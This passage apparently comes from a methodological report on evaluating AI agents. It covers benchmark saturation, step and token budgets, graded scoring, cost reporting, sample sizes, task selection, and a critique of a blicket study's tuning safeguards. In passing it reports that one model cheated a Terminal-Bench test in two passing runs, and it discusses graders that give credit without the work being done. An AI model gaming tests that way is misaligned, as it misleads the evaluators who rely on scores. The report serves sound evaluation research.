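### Building harder tasks

In June 2026, *OSWorld 2.0* introduced a harder successor to OSWorld, with 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes on the original. Claude Opus 4.8 had by then reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the original. By August the top system on OSWorld-Verified was at 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

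In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a written guide, match receipts in an email account to bank charges, react to a new email that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency. These parts depend on one another, so the task is more than a short one repeated many times.

The table shows results with a 500-step limit. A task counts as completed only if it passes every check. Partial credit reflects progress through checkpoints, which average 27 per task. The first three agents could send several actions in one step.

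| Agent | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

The harder tasks left the best agents plenty of room to improve, but the three weakest models scored near zero, completing only three to five tasks each. Partial credit clearly separates these three from Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not from one another. It also narrows the gaps between the top models. GPT-5.5 is level with Opus 4.7 on partial credit but 5 points behind on completed tasks. That 5-point gap is uncertain, because with 108 tasks, each completion rate near the top has a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

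The tasks vary enough in length to leave room for later models to improve. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. Completion rates on the longest tasks don't yet distinguish between agents, but they may once the shorter tasks have become easy.

The step limit strongly affects the ranking. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reports partial-credit scores at three step limits. Yutori makes Navigator n2 and supplied its scores.

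| Agent | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Navigator n2 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0% | 35.8% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 8.2% | 16.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 7.1% | 14.4% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.5 leads at 150 steps, but Navigator n2 is well ahead at 300. GPT-5.5's 26-point lead over Opus 4.7 nearly disappears by 500 steps. GPT-5.5's completion rate stays at about 13% at all three limits.

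Much of the early gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 comes from how the benchmark counts steps. GPT-5.5 could send several actions per step and averaged 95 steps per task, while Opus 4.7 sent one and averaged 318. With a 500-step limit, an average of 318 means at least 48% of Opus 4.7's runs went past 150 steps, where the lowest limit would have cut them off.

Harder tasks are expensive to run and take a lot of work to build. At $72.40 per task, one run of Opus 4.8 on the whole benchmark costs about $7,800. Before the developers accept a task, two people complete it independently, and the developers look for ways to earn credit without doing the work and for correct solutions that the grader rejects. Skipping such checks can create more work later. XLANG Lab, which leads the project, needed about ten people for two months to fix more than 300 reported problems in the first OSWorld.

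Agents have already used up some of the new headroom. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial credit and 41.7% of tasks completed, although Anthropic modified tasks and grading for that run. Meta reports that its Muse Spark 1.3 completed 32.0%. These runs use a later release of the benchmark, so the comparison with June's 20.6% is only approximate.

### How short a benchmark's useful life can be

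*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's set of puzzle games, went from floor to ceiling in about six months. An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a typical person who completed that level:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)².

If the person needs 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. At launch in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5% and the worst 0.1%. At least two people had completed each game, so all the games were solvable, but the scores barely separated the models.

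In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness uses the provider's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That run also used the adapted harness, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

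The harness explains only part of the increase in scores, because the best score under minimal conditions also rose from 0.5% to 62.7% by September. But the harness can determine whether a benchmark is still useful. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes some of the difficulties of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning and cut off older parts of the conversation.

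ARC Prize now reports both results because the standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the memory features its provider designed for it. ARC-AGI-3 scores can still rise on the standard harness. On the adapted harness, only measures other than the score can still show whether the best models are improving.

Near-zero scores at launch don't guarantee that a new benchmark will stay useful for years. If building the tasks takes a year and the best agents reach the ceiling in six months, the team needs to start on the next version before the first one saturates. Including tasks that vary widely in difficulty, as OSWorld 2.0 does, may keep a benchmark useful for longer.

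### Keeping the budget tight

Tightening the budget takes much less work than building new tasks, since the tasks and graders stay the same. For example, AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens on its cybersecurity tasks helps keep time horizons measurable. If a model solves nearly everything in the set, its success rate never falls to 80%, so the evaluator cannot estimate the task length at which it would.

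By the time AISI published its explanation, the cap made only one of the six longest tasks difficult for GPT-5.5 and none difficult for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six despite the cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and it succeeded every time on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. AISI acknowledges that the upper limits of both models' estimated horizons are very uncertain, and it is developing harder tests, including simulated networks with active defences.

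The main objection to a low cap is that it hides ability that matters for risk. A government that relies on the capped score may prepare for a weaker model than the one it faces, and the error grows as newer models make better use of large budgets. AISI itself makes this argument in its later work.

Evaluators can answer this objection by reporting two scores, one comparing what models do under the same token cap and one showing how far each can get with a large budget. AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports both how reliably they succeed and how hard a task they can solve. If the agents do not know their token limit, the same long runs can provide both scores, so the capped score adds almost no cost. Evaluators should report the two together, since readers may otherwise take the capped score for the model's full ability.

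A ceiling is also less of a problem when the aim is to find a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model solves every task with a large budget, the evaluator knows it can do at least that much, though not how much more. That may be enough to decide whether the model needs safeguards, in which case lowering the budget until it fails would add nothing to the decision.

Even when the goal is to rank agents, a tight budget can spread their scores for the wrong reason. On OSWorld 2.0, the 150-step limit produces a wide gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but much of that gap reflects whether an agent could send several actions at once. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, presents the 150-step limit as a way to show efficiency and the 500-step limit as closer to realistic long work. An evaluator who tightens a budget should likewise describe the result as a measure of efficiency.

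A limit on actions can also lower scores more than its designers intend. To save money, *ARC-AGI-3* stops an agent that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since an agent that slow could earn at most (1/5)² = 4% for the level. But the agent also loses every later level, because it must finish each one to reach the next, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries 1/15 of the weight. An agent that needed six times the human median there and then matched it on the other four would score about 93% without the limit and zero with it. How often this happens is unknown.

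### Giving credit beyond the pass mark

A score can reach its ceiling while agents are still improving. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its score hardly reflects this, because no game can score above 100%. *VISTA* (2026), which introduces a harness for such games, therefore also reports total actions to distinguish runs with the same score.

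In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue that much apparent saturation arises this way. Their main example is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests in which a better program earns a higher score. They sorted the ten best models into tiers, grouping models that could not be distinguished using the data. The benchmark's own score gave three tiers. When they rescored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems and all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but pass/fail scoring gave them the same credit regardless of the margin.

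Raising the pass mark seems the obvious solution. Researchers tested it by comparing 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 released later.

| Scoring rule | Tiers, ten best earlier models | Tiers, ten best later models | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Beat the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
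| Six pass marks per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Graded score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

A pass mark is most informative about agents that reach it roughly half the time. Raising it to the contest winner's score helps separate the newest models but leaves most earlier ones at the floor, because a single pass mark covers only a narrow band of ability wherever it is set. Six marks per task cover several bands, and a graded score covers the whole range. The 40 tasks tested are enough to reliably show a difference between one tier and several, but not between two and three. The test changed only the pass mark on old tasks, so it is weak evidence about new ones like those in OSWorld 2.0.

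The researchers' graded score compares a measured quantity, *J*, such as running time, with a simple baseline and a strong reference solution:

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base).

Suppose the task is to speed up a program that takes 80 seconds, and an expert has brought it down to 20. The score is 0 at the 80-second baseline and 1 at the expert's 20-second reference. Scores below 0 count as 0, scores above 3 count as 3, and a run that fails the validity checks scores 0 whatever its speed.

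| Agent's result | Pass mark of 20 seconds | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast but wrong output | Fail | 0 |
| 100 seconds | Fail | 0 |
| 40 seconds | Fail | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | Pass | 1 |
| 10 seconds | Pass | 1.5 |
| 5 seconds | Pass | 2 |
| 1 second | Pass | 3 (3.16 before the limit) |

With a logarithmic score, each halving of the time adds half a point, whether the program starts at 80 seconds or at 10, and measuring in minutes instead of seconds doesn't change the result. A linear score based on the speedup would give the one-second program 26 points, as much as matching the expert on 26 tasks. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks would account for 79% of a linear score, compared with 11% of a logarithmic one.

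The upper limit of 3 keeps weak references from inflating scores. If an expert made a program only 0.1% faster, an agent that doubled the program's speed would score about 693 without the limit. The limit helps, but excluding such tasks is better, because beating a weak reference is little evidence of an agent's ability.

### Where graded scores do not help

Graded scores need a quantity to measure, and many tasks have none. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug or change the right setting either does so or does not. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 have tests that compare a quantity with a threshold. Dong, Zhan and Hu found no such tests in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench.

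When a test already measures a quantity, recording it can take very little work and money. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must speed up a database query. The test measures the running time, checks it against a threshold and discards it. The researchers changed 13 tests to print the quantity, usually by adding one or two lines, and ran four models three times on each task for about $115 in total.

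Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail scores. On one optimisation task, all their runs passed, but Opus's median speedup was 10.9-fold, compared with 1.3-fold for the other two, about the same as the reference solution's. The printed figures also showed that a fourth model had cheated the test in two of its passing runs. But over all 13 tasks, the graded score separated only one of the tied pairs (p = 0.031), and that difference disappeared when the researchers counted only passing runs. Three runs per task can show a large difference on one task without establishing which model is better overall.

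The researchers also rescored four other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers with pass/fail | Tiers with graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software) | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |
| METR's software tasks | 3.7% | 3 | not available |

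The graded score helped on ALE-Bench and AlgoTune, where many runs beat the reference. On MLE-bench, pass/fail results already separated the models, and the graded score made the ranking slightly worse because a few extreme results added noise. On SWE-fficiency, giving partial credit for results below the reference worked best, producing five tiers. The benchmark's official score is continuous but produced only one tier, because it averages tasks in a way that lets failures dominate. How an evaluator combines scores across tasks can matter as much as how finely each task is graded.

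When the best agents already pass, an evaluator needs to reward how far they exceed the pass mark. Partial credit up to that mark helps with agents near the floor, such as the weaker ones on OSWorld 2.0. But on ALE-Bench, where the best agents were already passing, it left all ten in one tier.

### Reporting cost alongside the score

Cost can distinguish agents even on tasks that offer no finer measure of quality. Six of the ten best agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, all statistically tied, have published token counts, and their median token use per run varies by a factor of 7.3. For the four agents with calculable costs, the median cost ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 per run. The cheapest agent to run used the model with the highest price per token, so comparing token prices alone would have been misleading.

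ARC Prize publishes the cost of every run. The table shows GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
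| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapted harness, the scores are within about 3 points of each other, but the lowest effort costs about 35% more than the highest. More reasoning per move apparently saved money by reducing wasted play. The set has 55 games, so at high effort the model cost about $340 per game if it played each one once. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. The model's score suggests that it has matched people, but it still cost roughly 20 times as much.

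Time per task can also distinguish agents when their scores no longer do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the scores had been equal, many users would prefer the faster agent.

A score that combines quality and cost depends heavily on how much quality a dollar is assumed to be worth. When Dong, Zhan and Hu combined the two on ALE-Bench, changing the exchange rate from 0.5 to 2 reversed 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs in the ranking. Among later models, the combined score correlated negatively with the contest rating (rank correlation −0.35). They recommend reporting quality and cost separately and marking the agents that no rival beats on both. On OSWorld 2.0, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 completes the most tasks and GPT-5.5 costs about a third as much, so neither is better for every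 user.

Cost is a poor measure of ability. When models run in the same harness, differences in cost mostly reflect token prices and how much each model writes. A provider can change its prices without changing the model, so the report should give the number of tokens and the date of the prices.

### Telling a true ceiling from other causes

Before replacing a benchmark, an evaluator should check whether its tasks have become too easy. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the ten best agents in September 2026 each solved between 76% and 80%, scores too close to rank reliably. Together, they solved 91%. Luck and faulty tests explain some of that difference, but the individual agents were probably not at a ceiling, since each missed problems that another solved.

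Having too few tasks may be one reason the top agents are hard to separate. With 500 tasks, the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more, but the largest gap between agents next to each other in the ranking was 1.4 points. The number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a 1.4-point gap would take about (6.3 / 1.4)² ≈ 20 times as many tasks, or 10,000. Few teams can build that many. It is more realistic to report agents in tiers, and to add tasks or repeat runs only when a decision depends on separating two particular agents.

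Faulty tests can also make agents look alike. When other researchers strengthened the SWE-bench tests, the stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. At that rate, an agent with a published score of 78% would fall to about 64%, which leaves far more room for improvement. Among the 30 best agents, the group tied for first place shrank from 23 to 5. The stronger tests still did not separate any pair of neighbours in the ranking. They reversed 8 of 18 neighbouring positions, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours had been mostly noise.

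Graders also reject correct work. In one audit of OSWorld, about one in six failed runs should have passed. An evaluator should therefore run stricter tests on a sample of passes and have a person read a sample of failures. Reading failures takes less time as scores rise. An agent that scores 97% on 200 tasks has six failures, and a person can read them all. If all six are grading errors or impossible tasks, the agent has solved every task that can be solved. If they are real mistakes, the benchmark can still measure some improvement, though probably too little to rank several agents.

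The evaluator can compare the passing runs to find out whether the score is too coarse. If the solutions differ widely in speed, accuracy or size, a graded score may separate the agents without new tasks. If the solutions are equally good and also pass stricter tests, and the few remaining failures come from broken tasks, the agents have reached the limit of what the tasks can measure and the evaluator needs harder ones.

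The blicket agents that scored 100% under the standard rules were probably close to a true ceiling, because the grader only had to check an exact answer. Even so, an agent with a true success rate as low as about 90% could succeed in all 30 episodes, so more episodes might have revealed a small difference. Counting each agent's moves would have given a finer score without more episodes, with the simple routine's 22 moves as a reference. But rewarding short episodes could favour agents that stop before checking their answers, the same habit that let the bare agent avoid the rule change.

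## Running a pilot and fixing the settings before the main comparison

A small pilot can expose most ceilings, traps and truncated runs before the main comparison. It also provides the success rates needed to work out how many episodes to run. The pilot should use agents that won't be in the main comparison, because an evaluator who adjusts the settings while watching the agents being compared can end up favouring one of them.

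### The pilot grid

A simple pilot runs a weak, a middling and a strong agent at every combination of two or three task sizes and two or three step budgets. None of the three agents should be the system the evaluator hopes to promote, or an earlier version of it. If that system is a harness, the evaluator can run three different models in a plain harness. The strong agent should be about as capable as the best agent in the main comparison, or the pilot may miss a ceiling that only better agents reach.

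In the blicket pilots, Alderete and colleagues tested the same agents they later compared, all running on the same model, so they could not tell whether three objects would have challenged a weaker model.

If the agents don't know their step limit, runs at the largest budget also show how they would have done at smaller ones. A pilot with three task sizes, three agents and 20 episodes per combination then needs 180 episodes. Twenty episodes are enough to find a ceiling or a floor but not to rank agents. An agent with a true success rate of 50% will score between 30% and 70% in about 96% of such samples, and an agent that succeeds in all 20 could still have a true rate of only 86%.

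For each episode, the evaluator should record the task, random seed, answer, steps, tokens, time and cost, and whether the episode ended with a submission, at the limit or in a technical failure. If the task has a hidden event, such as a rule change, the log should also show whether the agent reached the event and what the agent saw afterwards.

The rules for dropping a cell should be in writing before the pilot starts. Reasonable ones are to drop a cell if:

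- neither a person nor a reference program can solve the task within the budget;
- the middling and strong agents both succeed at least 90% of the time, or all three agents succeed at most 10% of the time;
- more than 10% of any agent's episodes end at the limit, unless the evaluator wants to study tight budgets.

These thresholds are rules of thumb. With 20 episodes, each episode counts for 5 percentage points, so if a cell misses a threshold by one episode, the evaluator should run another 20 before dropping it. If several cells meet the thresholds, choosing the one with the widest gap between agents would partly select for luck. It is safer to choose the one that needs the least compute or to report them all.

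### How many episodes a comparison needs

To compare two agents with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of episodes per agent is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, the test will detect it four times out of five. The squared sum is about 7.85, so for rates of 90% and 70%,

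n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.20² ≈ 59.

| True success rates | Gap | Episodes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 20 points | 59 |
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 94 |
| 95% and 85% | 10 points | 137 |
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 389 |

An improvement in an agent takes more episodes to detect on easy tasks because it produces a smaller gap in success rates there. Under the logistic formula from the first section, an improvement that takes an agent from 50% to 73% would take it from 95% to only 98%. Detecting the first gap takes about 66 episodes per agent, and detecting the second takes about 540, even though the table shows that a gap of a given size takes fewer episodes to detect near 100%.

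By this standard, the blicket study's early comparisons were too small. With 30 episodes per agent in each condition, the formula gives about a 52% chance of detecting a true difference between 90% and 70%. To reach 80% power, the weaker agent's rate would have to be about 61% instead of 70%. The actual chances were lower because Alderete and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than the approximation and would need about 70 episodes where the formula gives 59. If one agent solved 27 of 30 episodes and another solved 21, Fisher's test would give p ≈ 0.10.

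With the same settings, an agent's score on 30 episodes can change by five from one batch to the next. In the changed-rule condition, the bare agent solved 23 of 30 episodes in the first batch and 28 of 30 in the second, which used a new random seed. The monitored agent solved 28 of 30 in the first batch, so its five-episode lead over the bare agent was the same size as the difference between the bare agent's two scores.

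With 50 episodes per agent, the comparison under the hard second rule had about a 73% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 70% raw accuracy. But only 30 of the bare agent's 50 episodes counted towards reasoning-eligible accuracy, and at that rate, getting 59 eligible episodes would take nearly 100 in total. An evaluator who plans to filter episodes should use the pilot to estimate how many will remain.

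When the score is a quantity rather than a pass or fail, the number of episodes needed depends on how much the score varies between attempts. For one coding task, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting a planned model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and that telling apart agents that use the same model takes 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

### More tasks or more attempts

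A hundred attempts at one task show how reliably an agent does that task, but not how it would do on others. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With N tasks and R attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

(σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N,

where σ_b² measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and μ_w how much results vary between attempts at the same task. Extra attempts reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both.

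Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on average, and three quarters of the variance comes from differences between tasks. Then the between-task variance σ_b² is 0.1875 and the mean within-task variance μ_w is 0.0625. One attempt at each of 100 tasks gives a standard error of 5 points. Using the same 100 episodes for five attempts at each of 20 tasks doubles it to 10 points.

That share is close to the median in Zhou and colleagues' data, which covers 16 models and 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the margin of error by at most 14%. Treating all the attempts as independent would make the margin of error for new problems about half as wide as it should be. Zhou and colleagues recommend running a pilot with two or three attempts per problem to estimate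 both terms, then spending the rest of the money on more problems.

Their models each wrote a single reply, and agents may vary more or less than that. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, by Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop tasks five times each. It got full credit every time on 42 of them and never on six, so repetition added very little. Repetition adds more for agents that often succeed by luck. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several software agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In five attempts, one agent would solve about 53% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so more than a third would have mixed results.

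Finding small differences on a fixed set of tasks still requires repeated attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score on all 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across its ten runs, so a single-run improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true 2-point difference takes about 9 full runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes about 36.

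Both agents should attempt the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. As evidence about new tasks, each task then counts as one observation, the difference between the two agents' scores, however many attempts it had. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with three attempts at each of five tasks, analyzed as five paired observations, not fifteen. In an earlier single run, one configuration had seemed to improve the score on one of the tasks by 0.3, but the two configurations scored exactly the same on that task when it was repeated.

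Trials within one session may not be independent either, because the agent remembers what it did before. *CogArena* (2026), which runs behavioural experiments on agents, warns that agents readily settle into a repeated policy. Allowing for this dependence changed 5.5% of its 920 test results and left the ranking of models unchanged. The more serious problem was that its shortest sessions had too few trials to detect the effects being tested.

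The blicket episodes under the hard second rule may all have been attempts at the same task. Alderete and colleagues write that they randomised the objects' roles "across runs", but they use "run" to mean a whole batch of episodes. In all 33 episodes of this batch that fell into the exactly-N trap, the agent answered A and B. Unless the researchers relabelled the objects for the analysis, every episode had the same blickets before and after the change. The results would then show how often each agent solves that one puzzle. A generator that varied the objects between episodes would have required no extra resources.

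### Keeping the tasks that 30% to 70% of agents solve

If a benchmark already has results from earlier agents, the evaluator can use them to choose tasks without a new pilot. Ndzomga tested a rule that keeps only tasks with a past pass rate of 30% to 70%. On seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. For example, it cut Terminal-Bench from 89 tasks to 39. Across the six benchmarks with known costs, it would save about $450 per agent.

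The smaller sets preserve rankings better than scores. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted scores explained 90% of the variation when the tests left out one agent at a time, but only 65% when they left out every agent with a particular harness. The rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. Rankings are more stable because a change that raises or lowers all the scores together doesn't affect their order. A raw score on the reduced set is therefore not comparable with one on the full benchmark.

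The rule fails if too few tasks fall within the band. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, only 4 of 65 did. The rule also needs enough past results. Ndzomga suggests 5 to 10 agents for a first estimate of the pass rates and about 15 for a stable selection.

Selection fails more seriously when the agents used for it are much weaker than those under test. If the new agents are 3 units stronger on the ability scale of the logistic formula, they will solve 90% to 98% of the tasks in the old 30–70% band, creating a ceiling effect. Tasks that the old agents solved only 5% of the time would now be the most informative, because the new agents would solve them about 50% of the time, but the selection rule has excluded them.

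Ndzomga recommends occasionally running the full benchmark and selecting tasks again if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. That threshold is lenient, because randomly chosen tasks averaged 0.82 in the same study. Evaluators could also run each new agent on a few tasks outside the band, especially hard ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts the benchmark scores of newly released models and found that a few results from the new model helped more than results from additional older models.

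New agents seem to threaten a reduced test's reliability more than new questions do. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that small subsets predicted how models compare on new questions almost as well as on the questions they were selected from.

An evaluator can check a subset of tasks by leaving out one agent, choosing the tasks using the others, and comparing the left-out agent's scores on the subset and the full set. Aggarwal and colleagues did this for nine agents and settled on 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks, which cut running time by 85%. The average error was 2.2 points with 50 tasks, but 4.4 with 49 and 4.2 with 51. There is no reason for 50 tasks to be twice as accurate as 49 or 51, so it is safer to expect an error of about 4 points.

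### Estimating difficulty before running any agents

A new benchmark has no past results from which to estimate how hard its tasks are. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of software tasks from the problem description, the existing code, the tests and the reference solution. A language model rates each task on features such as how much specialist knowledge it needs and how easily the agent can check its work. These ratings can be combined with a numerical summary of the text, and a regression converts them into a difficulty on the logistic scale. The task's difficulty and an agent's known ability together give the agent's predicted chance of success.

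Accuracy here is how often the method gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the method predicts | Agent's average success rate alone | With task features | With the actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on a familiar benchmark | 66–73% | 76–84% | 92–95% |
| A wholly new benchmark | 57–64% | 67–74% | 91% |

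Ge and colleagues describe the method's difficulty predictions for a new benchmark as a coarse first estimate. The predictions are accurate enough to avoid a pilot made up entirely of very easy or very hard tasks, but not to replace the pilot. Once a pilot has covered some of the tasks, the method becomes more accurate and can estimate the difficulty of the rest.

Difficulty estimates can also shorten the test of a new agent. After each result, the evaluator updates the estimate of the agent's ability and picks a task that the agent should solve about half the time. Ge and colleagues based the starting estimate on the known abilities of the agent's model and harness. That starting estimate was as accurate as one from about ten randomly chosen tasks. By about 40 tasks, the advantage over random selection had disappeared.

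### How a benchmark drifts towards one system

Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of episodes, and a developer runs 30 episodes of each in nine cells. The developer's own agent will lead by about 15 points on average, by chance, in the cell most favourable to it. If the developer builds the benchmark around that cell and publishes the same episodes, readers will see a large advantage that does not exist.

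Running new episodes in the same cell would remove this illusion. But if the developer's agent really is better in that cell and worse in the other eight, the lead would reappear and would show only that the agent suits the chosen setting.

Repeated adjustment can have the same effect even when nobody intends it. Aggarwal and colleagues let a coding agent search for better ways to choose 32 tasks from OSWorld 2.0 and predict a model's full score from them. The coding agent tried 34 methods and saw the error on six models after each one. The error on those models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but on a seventh model, whose results the coding agent never saw, it rose from 3.90 to 4.00. A developer who revises a benchmark 34 times while watching the same agents faces the same risk, and should keep at least one agent and one set of tasks unseen until the end.

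*Identical Runs, Different Results* gives a similar warning about a single task. Its agents tuned their code on one year's data, and their gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year.

### How far the blicket study's safeguards go

The blicket study tested an architecture from Amigo AI, and all four authors list an affiliation with the company. They completed 23 experimental runs, totalling 2,541 episodes, at a cost of about $1,950. Between runs they revised both the benchmark and the agents, and they devised their main measure after the fourth run. The paper's summary table covers seven of the 23 runs. All the agents used models from one family.

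Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fitted the architecture to the benchmark, and they took several precautions. After the first batch with the changed rule, they pre-registered a replication (fixed its plan in advance) and ran it with a new random seed.

| Agent | First batch (of 30) | Replication (of 30) | Later batch (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 23 | 28 | 45 |
| Graph | 23 | 21 | 41 |
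| Monitored | 28 | 26 | 44 |

The monitored agent's lead over the graph agent was about 17 points both times, which is encouraging, but its 17-point lead over the bare agent became a 7-point deficit. The replication also gives weaker support than an independent test would, because the planned analysis pooled it with the first batch and so reused the result that had prompted it. On its own, the replication gives p ≈ 0.21 for the lead over the graph agent. All three batches together give p ≈ 0.03 with a two-sided test.

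After choosing the hard second rule in a trial run, the researchers tested it on 50 new episodes per agent, so that luck in the trial could not inflate the result. But they had picked the rule knowing that their own agent did well under it.

New random seeds protect against an unusual draw of episodes, but they don't remove bias in the rules, sizes and budgets the researchers chose. For example, the paper cites the reversal at 125 steps in support of its 75-step limit. The reversal probably came too late to determine the choice, but it is still a poor argument for a limit because it depends on which system wins.

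Of the safeguards, the published null results are the most persuasive evidence against the whole result being an artefact of tuning. If tuning alone could produce an advantage on this benchmark, repeatedly redesigning the context graph should have produced one in the order and chance conditions too. But the changed-rule condition may simply have been easier to tune for.

Together, the precautions make it unlikely that one lucky batch explains the results under the hard second rule. They don't show that the architecture would help on a test someone else designed. Alderete and colleagues say the definitive check would be a different benchmark with a similar change of rule. An easier step would be to freeze the agents and let an outside group choose the next set of object counts, rules and budgets.

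### An invented example, from pilot to final settings

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company has built a memory module for agents that match invoices to bank payments. It wants to know whether the module helps a mid-priced model, and would adopt it if the model improved by 15 points.

The evaluator runs the pilot with three models of different strength, all without the module. Each model attempts 20 tasks at each of three sizes (4, 8 and 16 invoices), for a total of 180 episodes. Each episode has a limit of 160 steps, but the agents do not know this, so the evaluator can use the same episodes to calculate the results at 40 and 80 steps.

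| Invoices | Step limit | Weak (of 20) | Middling (of 20) | Strong (of 20) | Most limit hits by one agent (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 80 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 160 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 40 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| 8 | 80 | 6 | 12 | 17 | 2 |
| 8 | 160 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| 16 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 16 | 80 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 16 | 160 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 6 |

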